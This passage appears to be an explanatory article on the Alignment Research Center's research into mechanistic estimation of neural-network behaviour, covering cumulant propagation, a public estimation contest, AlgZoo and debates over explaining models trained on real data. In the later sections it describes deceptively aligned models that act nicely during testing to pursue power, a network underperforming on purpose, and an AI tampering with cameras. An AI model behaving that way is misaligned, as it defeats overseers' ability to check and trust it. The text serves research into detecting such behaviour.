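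A similar method estimates how often a random logical formula is true. It also estimates the permanent of a matrix of random 1s and −1s, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every term is added and none is subtracted. ARC has since developed relatively general methods for averages of random products. It has not solved the half-space problem when a learning algorithm has chosen the boundaries.

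### Cumulant propagation

The main result so far is about neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each neuron receives a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who wrote the thesis.) Each network has L hidden layers of n neurons. The researchers draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, then hold the weights fixed and estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson instead fixed the inputs and averaged over the weights.

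Random networks are an easy case of the principle in one important respect, because they have no learned structure to explain. The random weights are the context c, and θ and π are both empty. Success therefore shows that a mechanistic method can compete with sampling in this case, but it does not test whether explanations help.

The method is cumulant propagation. Christiano and colleagues introduced it for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, but judged it inadequate as a universal estimator. Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants capture dependence among three or more quantities that the lower orders miss. For a normal distribution, the higher-order cumulants are all zero. In a wide random network, the input to each neuron is the sum of many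 small contributions, so it is nearly normal and the higher-order cumulants are small.

The algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time.

1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix W, it updates the cumulants exactly. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A cumulant of order k needs k copies of W.
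3. At each activation function, it replaces the function with the first terms of its Hermite expansion, which gives the best polynomial approximation for a normal variable with that neuron's estimated mean and variance. It then uses the polynomial to calculate approximate cumulants for the neurons' outputs.
4. It repeats these two updates until it reaches the final layer, where the estimated means are the answer.

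For a ReLU neuron whose input z has mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion begins 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1). The constant 0.40 is the mean output. If two such neurons have inputs with a covariance of 0.1, the linear terms give their outputs a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025. The quadratic terms add 0.0008, and the total, 0.0258, is correct to four decimal places. At width 256, a typical correlation between two neurons is about 1/16, so the later terms matter even less.

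The same shortcut fails for a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance. The linear term gives 0.25, but the correct value is about 0.34, and widening the network does not reduce the error. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. For variances, they evaluate a one-dimensional integral.

Finally, they choose a maximum order K and ignore most cumulants above it, in effect presuming no further dependence. When K is odd, they also keep one total from the next order up. The squared error then shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. When they removed the extra total and the separate treatment of repeated neurons, the error stopped shrinking with width, as they had predicted from their analysis.

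### How it compares with sampling

Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of the network to reach a squared error of ε². Each run takes time proportional to n², so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that basic cumulant propagation reaches the same error in time of the same order. A factorized version, which stores the higher cumulants in compressed form, takes time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of order n.

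The theorems hold for a fixed number of layers as the width n grows. The error tolerance ε may shrink no more quickly than some power of 1/n, and the faster version requires ε² to be of order 1/n² or smaller. The activation functions must also be polynomials, which excludes ReLU. The researchers believe they could extend the proofs to general activation functions with more work.

Their experiments use ReLU and suggest that the advantage appears at realistic widths. For networks with 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in places by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. A method that spreads its sample points evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results were similar for tanh and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, although for these two functions the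 researchers computed some one-dimensional integrals by evaluating the integrands at 100 fixed points. They acknowledge that this is arguably not sample-free, and so perhaps not mechanistic.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations and assume efficient code for symmetric tables of numbers, but nobody has written such code for this purpose. When Wu and colleagues measured running time, their algorithms' advantage over sampling was generally smaller, though they still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to inefficient Python code.

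### Rare events and training

ARC cares most about probabilities too small to observe. To test estimates of such probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They compared third-order cumulants with sampling on 205 random networks of width 256, using a similar amount of compute for each, which allowed 5,695 sampling runs.

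Sampling breaks down once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. If the true value is 1 in 100,000, the event never occurs in about 94% of attempts, which return 0, and most of the others return a figure nearly 18 times too high. On average this is worse than always guessing 0. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times lower than that threshold. It outperformed every alternative down to about 2 in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than the threshold. Below that, no method did much better than guessing 0.

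One alternative used the same samples to estimate the mean and variance of the input to the last function, then estimated the tail probability from a normal distribution. It did worse, mostly because it ignored third and higher cumulants. Another also estimated the third cumulant from the samples and did better, but still not as well as computing the cumulants from the weights. So knowing the weights does help with rare events, at least when the rare event is one neuron in a random network crossing a threshold. A catastrophic output from a trained model would depend on far more complicated structure.

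One can also train a network on these estimates, because they change smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers, and called this mechanistic distillation. They joined the two networks into one that receives the same input twice, then estimated the average squared difference between their outputs from the estimated means and covariances. The student learned well without processing any samples, though slightly less efficiently than one trained in the usual way with batches of 36 inputs.

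The researchers offer two possible reasons. Their guarantees apply only to random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Also, random sampling errors partly cancel over many training steps, whereas a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time.

### Depth and the public contest

The algorithms' biggest weakness on random networks is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. At K = 3, doubling the number of layers therefore makes the squared error about eight times larger, while sampling's error does not grow with depth. With 8 hidden layers and width 256, the algorithms began to fall behind sampling at K = 4. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

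ARC has made this weakness the subject of a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's average output within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling, although the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

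The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers, and the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order method combined with small trained networks. The next round, Phase 1, used 32 layers and offered $50,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Its compute budget was roughly enough to run each network on 65,000 random inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. When it was published, the organisers were still re-running the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks to settle the prizes.

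*A technique census of Phase 1*, which a participant wrote with the help of a language model, surveys the published entries and gives some idea of what went wrong. One team found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. Small errors in the estimated means accumulated from layer to layer. Combining sampling with analytic estimates worked better. One entry used the estimates to correct for random variation in the sample, which improved a sampler by a factor of about 2.4. Nobody has peer-reviewed the survey, and the entrants at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing, so their methods are unknown.

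The outcome is evidence against the idea that a suitable estimator for deep networks will be found soon. Entrants had a strong incentive to use whatever worked best, and at 32 layers that was mostly sampling. The outcome does not refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that such an estimator exists. Wu and colleagues believe that a sample-free algorithm exists whose error does not grow with depth, but they have not found it.

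For Phase 2, the organisers chose networks with 16 layers and width 1,024 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width is now 1/64, the same as in the networks with 4 hidden layers and width 256 on which ARC's algorithms did well. If the conjectured formula holds, the error at K = 3 should be about 500 times smaller than in Phase 1. Entries close on 17 October 2026. Most of the prize money depends on the score alone, but ARC also awards, at its discretion, a prize for the best algorithmic contribution. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) state a preference for "mechanistic" methods, so its researchers will have to decide case by case which entries qualify.

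## From an explanation that exists to one that can be found

Cumulant propagation needs no advice to beat sampling on a random network, because a random network has no learned structure for π to explain. Trained networks do have such structure. But in their basic form, both of ARC's conjectures concern only whether a good π exists, so they could both be true and still leave ARC with no way to find one. ARC concedes that this makes its main statement of the matching sampling principle, on its face, not very useful.

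Trying every possible π is hopeless, because even a 1,000-bit advice string has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, and the π for a large network could be as long as its list of weights. Studying the finished network may not be enough either. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633, and when the primes have several hundred digits, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product on ordinary computers. Someone who watched the multiplication would already know the factors, and ARC similarly hopes to get π by watching the training.

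### Train and explain

ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle adds two algorithms. The training algorithm T takes a string of random bits s, called the seed, and returns the network's parameters θ. The seed determines every random choice in training, such as the initial weights and the examples used at each step. The explaining algorithm takes the same seed and returns the explanation π, so it can follow every step of training and build the explanation as structure forms in the weights.

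The claim is that every architecture M has an estimator G_M for which every T has a suitable explaining algorithm. The explaining algorithm may take no longer than T, up to a constant factor. G_M must still be mechanistic and match sampling in time and accuracy, but the accuracy condition now averages over seeds s as well as contexts c:

E_{c,s}[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

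Here θ and π come from the same seed.

The basic principle is the special case where T and the explaining algorithm both have unlimited computing power, so T can pick the worst possible parameters and the explaining algorithm can pick the most helpful advice. ARC expects that under any limits on T's time or memory, an explaining algorithm with the same limits can still find advice that works. Wu and colleagues likewise think that a mechanistic method will probably need the training history to handle a learned network. They suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part.

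If explaining a model takes as long as training it, the total computation doubles. ARC calls this an alignment tax (the extra resources needed for an aligned system) of 100%, and considers it a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. But the formal condition would also allow an explaining algorithm that always took 50 times as long as training, and few developers would pay for that. Developers would also have to run the explaining algorithm from the start of training. To explain a model they already had, they would need a very detailed record of its training or have to train it again.

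"Train and explain" is still an existence claim, but now about an algorithm. Researchers would need to invent it only once for each training method, instead of searching for a new π for every network. The accuracy condition averages over seeds, so π could be badly wrong for an occasional seed.

### A seed that explains nothing

AlphaZero, a neural network that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, shows that a complete description of a network can explain little about its behavior. As the Alignment Research Center's staff account points out, AlphaZero had no training set. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, therefore determines every weight. But the only obvious way to use the program and seed is to rerun the training, which returns the weights that an estimator already has. This would not help it estimate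 how often AlphaZero beats a given opponent.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture has a similar weakness. The following argument is not ARC's, but it needs only the definitions. Suppose someone has an efficient generator, a program that turns a 1,000-bit seed into a reversible circuit. Suppose they also know that every circuit it produces has property P, meaning it has no hits. Let π be the seed. The verifier V runs the generator on π and accepts if the result is the circuit it is checking. This takes polynomial time and works for every circuit the generator can produce. It also has practically no effect on how many random circuits V accepts, because 1,000-bit seeds produce at most about 10³⁰¹ circuits, a vanishing share of those possible at n = 20.

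Such circuits cannot refute the conjecture, because each one's seed is short advice that V can check. But the seed doesn't explain why the circuit has no hits. Any explanation would be in whatever convinced people that the generator always works, and V doesn't use that. V would still accept the generator's circuits if half of them had hits.

The same trick works for trained networks if the training program is efficient and its seed is much shorter than the list of weights. In practice, software generates all the random numbers it needs from a short seed. A network version of the conjecture could therefore be true of every network anyone ever trains without giving ARC an explanation it could use.

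### What useful advice might look like

ARC wants to predict a chess network's results without playing the games. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, it adds that the predicted chance of winning should fall in positions where the network plays badly on purpose. No output would include a statement that the network "is not trying", and nobody could learn the rules of chess by reading π.

ARC has no settled format for such advice. Its staff account gives a best guess based on two measures of how complicated a string of bits is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, while a million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits. But the coin flips have no structure, so calling them random covers everything important about them.

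Sophistication is meant to measure only a string's structure. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set capturing that structure. The set must contain the string and be small enough that the bits needed to pick the string out of it look random. For the coin flips, the set is all strings of a million bits, so their sophistication is close to zero. If someone writes every coin flip down twice, the set becomes all strings made of doubled bits, which also takes only a short program to specify but captures a real pattern.

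Neither measure limits how long the program may run, so AlphaZero counts as simple on both. If the program has to finish in much less time than training took, it can no longer rerun the training and must contain some of what the training found. The staff account suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, starting with the short one that repeats the whole training, with each later program longer and faster than the one before. But being longer and faster can't be enough, because a program that resumes training from a saved copy of the half-trained network would qualify and explain very little.

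ARC has also proposed a related approach that uses compression. Suppose researchers find an estimator that needs no advice and works on every program that nobody can compress efficiently. To handle a structured program θ, they give the estimator a compressed version of θ as π. ARC hopes that any structure capable of misleading the estimator also makes θ easier to compress, so that nothing misleading remains after compression. Unpacking π can't take much longer than writing out θ, which rules out using AlphaZero's seed as π. ARC is unsure whether one could find π alongside training.

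All of this is tentative. The staff account calls many of the ideas half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Training one layer

In November 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on a case with some learned structure, a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights W leading into that layer are random, and training sets only the weights v leading out of it. ARC split the task into two problems:

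1. Given W, v and a suitable π, estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does. This has to work for every v, on average over W.
2. When gradient descent has trained v to imitate some target function, compute π from the full record of the training, in time proportional to its length.

ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here. In a random network, the high-order cumulants are small enough to drop, but some choices of v make them the largest. ARC instead approximates the value that enters the final activation function with a polynomial in the inputs, expanded in Hermite polynomials, and puts the coefficients into π.

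With a single normally distributed input x, the polynomial might be 2 + 3x + (x² − 1). The coefficients directly give its mean, 2, and its variance, 3² × 1 + 1² × 2, or 11. With many inputs, the coefficients fill large tables, and the higher cumulants become infinite sums over combinations of these tables. π has room for the tables it needs as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, and ARC believes the tables can be learned in parallel with gradient descent.

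The remaining task is to calculate the sums quickly. Brute force is enough if the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input. Otherwise the algorithm has to recognise which terms are negligible and skip them, and ARC had not yet worked out how. This is the best example so far of advice that an estimator could use, but it covers only one trained layer in a very wide network with normally distributed inputs. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed learned networks as a key open challenge.

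### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These process the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. In ARC's sense, explaining one of these networks means giving a good mechanistic estimate of its accuracy on random inputs.

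| Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | State of ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial, with no estimate that matches sampling |

ARC understands the smallest network well enough to have built a perfect version by hand. After the handmade network reads x₀ and x₁, one hidden neuron holds x₁ − x₀ and the other holds x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0. For the inputs 3 and 1, they hold 0 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second position. In the trained network, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. This makes the network wrong on a thin wedge of inputs, whose width gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured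 rate.

ARC uses surprise accounting to judge whether an explanation is complete. It adds the surprise, in bits, of the facts checked for the explanation to whatever surprise remains in the result. An explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into choosing the network. For the smallest network, ARC checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights and four comparisons between coefficients, which account for 18 bits. It also checked two near-equalities to one part in 2¹¹, which add 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training had to select.

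That analysis examined the network's behaviour region by region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC kept the work manageable with approximate symmetries. For the one with 432, it had to look for meaningful neurons instead. One neuron approximately holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more compute similar quantities. ARC extended the idea into a handmade network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the errors in the approximations become harder to ignore.

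ARC has made this network an open challenge. Sampling is hard to beat, since 10,000 random inputs estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC suggests testing a method on many noisy copies of the network, because a single estimate could be right by luck.

Outsiders have tried too. Keane studied one of the circuits and found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy. He calls his own description lengthy, with a fair amount of hand-waving. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* claims to have computed the larger network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private and a language model wrote the summary. The reported figure agrees with a sampled one to six decimal places. An exact calculation would be unlikely to agree so closely with an independent sample unless the sample had tens of billions of inputs, so the commenter may only have sorted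 the same sampled errors into categories.

In the same discussion, ARC replied that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone, but that it could not yet do it. The published analysis starts from the finished weights, so it does not directly test "train and explain". But recording the training of a 432-parameter network takes almost no resources, and ARC has yet to show that such a record makes the network easier to explain.

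### Is finding explanations feasible?

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano made an early case that explanations can be found, though he also called finding them the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. He argued that once we can formally define an explanation and check one, finding explanations becomes a search problem with a clear objective. If an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, a random search for it should take no longer than a random search for the model. The same might hold for each small step of a local search, and so plausibly for gradient descent.

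He also gave a counterexample to the assumption about size. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write. Some regularities in the cells' behavior may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be larger than the rules. Christiano's answer uses gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. They produce a large correlation only if the grid is big enough for gliders to emerge often by chance, so a search that uses as much computing as the simulation should find them too. This argument seems right for common patterns, but it is less reassuring about a pattern that matters on only one input in a billion.

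Christiano also argued that failure to find explanations might reveal a worse problem. Developers need to distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that tamper with the sensors. If no efficient method could learn that distinction even from perfectly labelled examples, then in a deep sense the model would not "know" it was tampering. He expected that an argument that this distinction can be learned would more likely than not suggest that explanations can be found too. At the time he had no strong argument for either claim and no convincing counterexample.

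In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, Christiano gives less than even odds of finding explanations efficiently enough. His limited optimism comes from the history of mathematics, in which people have found and reliably explained thousands of surprising phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviour, and he hopes it could also find the explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search. It is far from certain that they will, because "train and explain" does not require G_M to check π, so it lacks the clear objective that his 2022 argument relied on. The mathematical record is also less encouraging about cost. Mathematicians still count an explanation as a success if it takes 100 times as much work as the discovery, but a developer would have to pay for the equivalent of 100 training runs.

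In "train and explain", the explaining algorithm only has to handle networks that an actual training process produced, and it has access to how that process produced them. One reader called the plan a bet on P = NP, which would be a fair worry if ARC wanted to find advice for every possible circuit. Explaining a network from its finished weights alone might be much harder, particularly if the weights had been deliberately obfuscated.

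Experience with interpretability gives mixed, indirect evidence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a more encouraging October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Nanda doubts that such findings can guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something quite different in combination. ARC's π need not make sense to people, which removes one obstacle, but it must capture all of the learned structure.

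ARC says it is prepared to give up any method that scales worse than training does. Christiano thinks that if the programme is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success, much lower than his odds on finding explanations. This is partly because the methods would also have to answer questions that sampling cannot, and work on models trained on real-world data.

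## Explaining networks trained on data from the world

Both of ARC's conjectures concern computations that someone can write down in full. A reversible circuit is a list of gates, and ARC states the matching sampling principle for uniformly random input bits. But no formula describes a chatbot's inputs. Its developers have only a large sample of text, from which the network has learned facts that nobody could deduce from mathematics alone.

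### "Barack" and "Obama"

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks ARC's plan is most likely to fail here. He published his critique in 2025, after leaving, and ARC recommends it to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi's example is GPT-2, which follows "Barack" with "Obama". The network contains only an association between the two words, which training put there because they often appeared together. It does not contain the history behind that association, such as the 2008 election and the politics that led to it. Matolcsi calls the association an empirical regularity, meaning a fact about the data that one can learn only from observation and that has no explanation inside the network. An explanation of GPT-2 has to start from such facts, as a proof starts from axioms.

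But suppose a model has behaved nicely on every test prompt that called for it. An explanation that treated this as just another fact learned from the data would be useless for safety, because a deceptively aligned model would pass the same tests. For such a model, a good explanation would break the nice behaviour down into an aim, such as gaining power, and a judgement that appearing nice during testing serves that aim. Matolcsi knew of no definition that would let an explanation accept "Obama" as a brute fact while requiring it to account for the nice behaviour.

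### What to spend the effort on

When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to avoid drawing a sharp line. An algorithm would search for explanations using a fixed percentage of the computing power used in training. A scoring rule would reward it for explaining what mattered most. ARC hoped the algorithm would explain everything that could hide deception before its budget ran out. Choosing a scoring rule that directs the effort to the right places is called the capacity allocation problem.

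Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them. A rule that rewarded better explanations could lead the algorithm to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never used. Such discoveries could take any amount of computation, and the algorithm might never reach the deception.

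ARC answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi doubts that this has a clear meaning, since it makes little sense to ask what a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list "understands". Explaining only the model's thinking and ignoring its picture of the world would not help much either, because the two are probably hard to separate. People cannot explain many facts about their own psychology, and he expects the same to be true of AI systems.

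Another idea was to join a catastrophe detector to the model, ask why the combination so rarely reports a catastrophe, and explain only the parts of the model that affect the answer. But ARC had no method for working backwards through the detector to find those parts.

A defender of the plan replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. In reducing the training loss, it memorises "Obama" but compresses many observations of falling fruit into a general rule, without being told to treat them differently. A search for explanations run in parallel with training might therefore accept as brute facts only what training had memorised. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training has to find a model that performs well, and a preference for simplicity may be enough for that. The search for explanations also has to expose a hidden aim, even when doing so makes the account of the model's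 performance neither simpler nor more accurate.

### Can ARC avoid the problem?

Hilton at first defended a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought this would probably be useful for something even if ARC's intended applications failed. Matolcsi replied that even this goal would require an answer about empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic alignment application can avoid the question, if only because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from empirical data.

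He could think of only one possible exception, which was to make the whole problem formal. A generative network turns random noise into realistic inputs, the model responds to them, and a third network classifies each response as catastrophic or not. If the noise comes from a normal distribution, the probability of catastrophe is a well-defined property of the three networks combined, with no unknown distribution involved.

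This moves the difficulty to the generative network, which must also follow "Barack" with "Obama" to produce realistic text and learned to do so from the same kind of data. Matolcsi worried that the algorithm would waste computation explaining why the generator produces the text it does. Another participant answered that if explaining a network adds only modestly to the computation needed to train it, developers could explain the generator while training it too. Matolcsi accepted that the extra computation was not a separate objection, but the generator's training would still raise the original question about real data.

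The formal version also leaves out much of what matters. A model that searches the web or talks to people depends on things outside all three networks. The resulting probability applies only to inputs drawn from the generator, so if real users send something the generator almost never produces, even a perfect estimate could miss the danger. Hilton did not find the exception compelling. He still thought it easier to work out formal explanations first and return to empirical regularities afterwards, though he came to think ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

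### Christiano's reply

In 2026, Christiano answered Matolcsi with the bolder position that ARC must explain everything in a purely computational system. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat even some logical facts as brute facts, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano found that worrying, because if ARC may assume the value of a queen in an explanation, it is hard to see why it may not assume that a model tells the truth. Under his new position, if losing its queen makes a chess network 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to predict even this figure mechanistically, and it cannot attribute a failure to do so to an empirical regularity.

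Explaining everything seems to take even more work than explaining the important things. Christiano proposes replacing the single estimator G with a family, G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. If X is chosen at random, π can be empty, as it was for random networks. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for a single π of roughly the same size that helps with typical questions about the network. π contains the structure that the network has learned, but not the endless unstructured detail in its behaviour. G_m captures more of that detail as m grows. ARC's earlier example of a circuit that ignores most of its input bits divided the work between π and the estimator in the same way.

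An algorithm builds up π during training, as in "train and explain", to make sense of the network as a whole, so nobody has to decide which questions π should be about. Christiano notes, however, that a very specific question, which takes n bits to pick out, may need another n bits of advice.

Empirical regularities remain only where data comes from an unknown distribution. There, Christiano wants to learn facts about the data as machine learning usually does, by training a flexible model to make good predictions. One would then take those facts as given and explain the network's behaviour mechanistically. If an AI system uses a calculator, for example, one of the learned facts might be that the calculator gives correct results. He accepts that this leaves open how to allocate capacity among facts about the world. He proposes learning whatever one needs to predict the network's training loss,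 which should include at least everything the network could have learned about its environment.

Preferring simple facts is meant to stop this process from accepting "the model behaves nicely" as a fact about the data. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, while Christiano estimates that "the model M always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as M itself. In principle, the data could come from a process that draws situations at random and discards every one in which M would misbehave, but no sensible learning method would settle on such a strange hypothesis. He expects a large collection of simpler facts to be enough to derive how well the model performs. Some data, such as pairs (x, y) from a completely random function, can only be listed. But a model capable of misalignment does a lot of internal work, such as planning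 and remembering, and Christiano thinks this work can be separated from a smaller hypothesis about the data.

### A normal distribution with an unknown mean

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) staff account argues that one may sample the inputs, as long as one analyses the model mechanistically. This may seem to break ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The account defends sampling on the grounds that training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised "the parameters of nature" in that way.

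The account's simplest case has inputs x that are single numbers from a normal distribution with a known variance, here 1, and an unknown mean μ. The task is to estimate the average of f(x) from T samples. Ordinary sampling runs f on every sample and averages the results, with an expected squared error of Var[f(x)]/T. The alternative has two steps:

1. Average the samples to estimate μ. The expected squared error of this estimate is 1/T.
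2. Calculate g(μ), the average of f over a normal distribution with the estimated mean, without running f on the samples.

A small error in μ changes the answer by about g′(μ) times as much, so for large T the estimate's squared error is about g′(μ)²/T. For a normal distribution with variance 1, g′(μ) equals the covariance between x and f(x). Both methods' squared errors therefore fall as 1/T, but the alternative's is ρ² times that of sampling, where ρ is the correlation between x and f(x). Since ρ² is at most 1, the alternative does at least as well, and the two methods are equally accurate only when f is a straight line.

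The gain depends heavily on f. If μ is 0 and f is a ReLU, the squared error falls only from 0.34/T to 0.25/T. If f instead outputs 1 when x exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, its average is about 0.00135, and the squared error is about 70 times smaller than with sampling. With 10,000 samples, the typical error falls from 27% of the true value to about 3%.

All of this assumes that the inputs have a normal distribution. Suppose that 1 input in 100 comes from a normal distribution three times as wide, and that f now outputs 1 when x exceeds 6. The two-step method would put the probability of a 1 at about 1 in a billion, when it is actually about 1 in 4,400. More samples would improve the estimate of the mean but would not correct this error. Ordinary sampling would reveal it, since about 23 of every 100,000 inputs would exceed 6.

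The staff account accepts that the method needs some prior assumption about the distribution. It suggests richer families, including the distributions produced by passing normally distributed noise through a diffusion model with random parameters (diffusion models are the networks behind many image generators). Using such a family would require inferring a whole network's parameters from the data instead of a single mean.

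### Does the reply answer the objection?

For a purely computational system, such as a chess network, an explanation can no longer assume the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and a bad estimate counts as a failure. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. π now has to capture all of a network's learned structure, which ARC cannot yet do for a network with 432 parameters.

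For real data, the objection now concerns the boundary between facts about the inputs and facts about the network. Christiano's appeal to simplicity works if whatever learns about the data has no access to M. Given M's weights, "inputs on which M behaves nicely" is a short description, so the strange hypothesis is no longer complicated. This is a practical concern because his proposal chooses facts that help predict M's loss and trains the data model to predict what he calls intermediate quantities. If those include M's activations, a regularity in M's behavior could be treated as a fact about the world. His reply does not specify the quantities, so it is unclear whether the method would keep facts about the inputs separate from facts about the network.

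In a trained network, the same weights encode both information about the data and how the network uses it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that alignment needs a statistical theory of how structure in the data shapes structure inside models. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and may then behave differently on new inputs. Christiano's separation would have to assign that difference to the networks, since the data is the same for both.

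The claim that nature is not trying to fool anyone also has exceptions. One, noted in the staff account, is data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples. Another is that a growing share of a model's inputs comes from other AI systems, including web pages they wrote and messages from other agents. Training has optimised those systems too, so one cannot assume they are harmless.

Other agents are another difficulty. People expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. Matolcsi thinks explanations of AI behaviour will also need to appeal to agents' competence and goals, since tracing every action of every agent would take far too long. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the diamond is safe or the AI has tampered with the cameras. The same problem arises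 if the AI hires people or builds another AI to guard the vault. Christiano agrees that people would then be uncertain whether the new AI was aligned, and says the AI that built it would be uncertain too. ARC aims to align systems built with current methods and does not promise that every AI those systems build will be aligned.

### What nobody has tried

ARC's experiments and proofs on matching sampling have not tested any of this, because they fix the distribution of inputs in advance, both for Wu and colleagues' random networks and for the trained networks in ARC's AlgZoo. ARC has not yet demonstrated the two-step method on a network trained on real text or images, with a description of the data learned from samples.

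According to the staff account, ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, but in the months before June 2026 it went from not knowing how to approach the subject to having a set of well-defined technical questions. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts real data in a second phase of the project, after explanations of purely computational behaviour. He thinks ARC could test his approach fairly quickly once it has such explanations, and expects that if the approach fails on real data, it will probably have failed in settings such as a Python interpreter too.

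## Estimating the probability of rare catastrophic outputs

When ARC estimates the probability of a catastrophe, it can put off part of the problem of real-world data, because developers may choose the input distribution themselves. The task, low probability estimation, starts with a model M, a catastrophe detector C and an exactly specified distribution D of inputs. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for a random input x from D

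when this probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers it an advantage that this number is mathematically well defined, unlike an informal idea such as "the diamond is safe".

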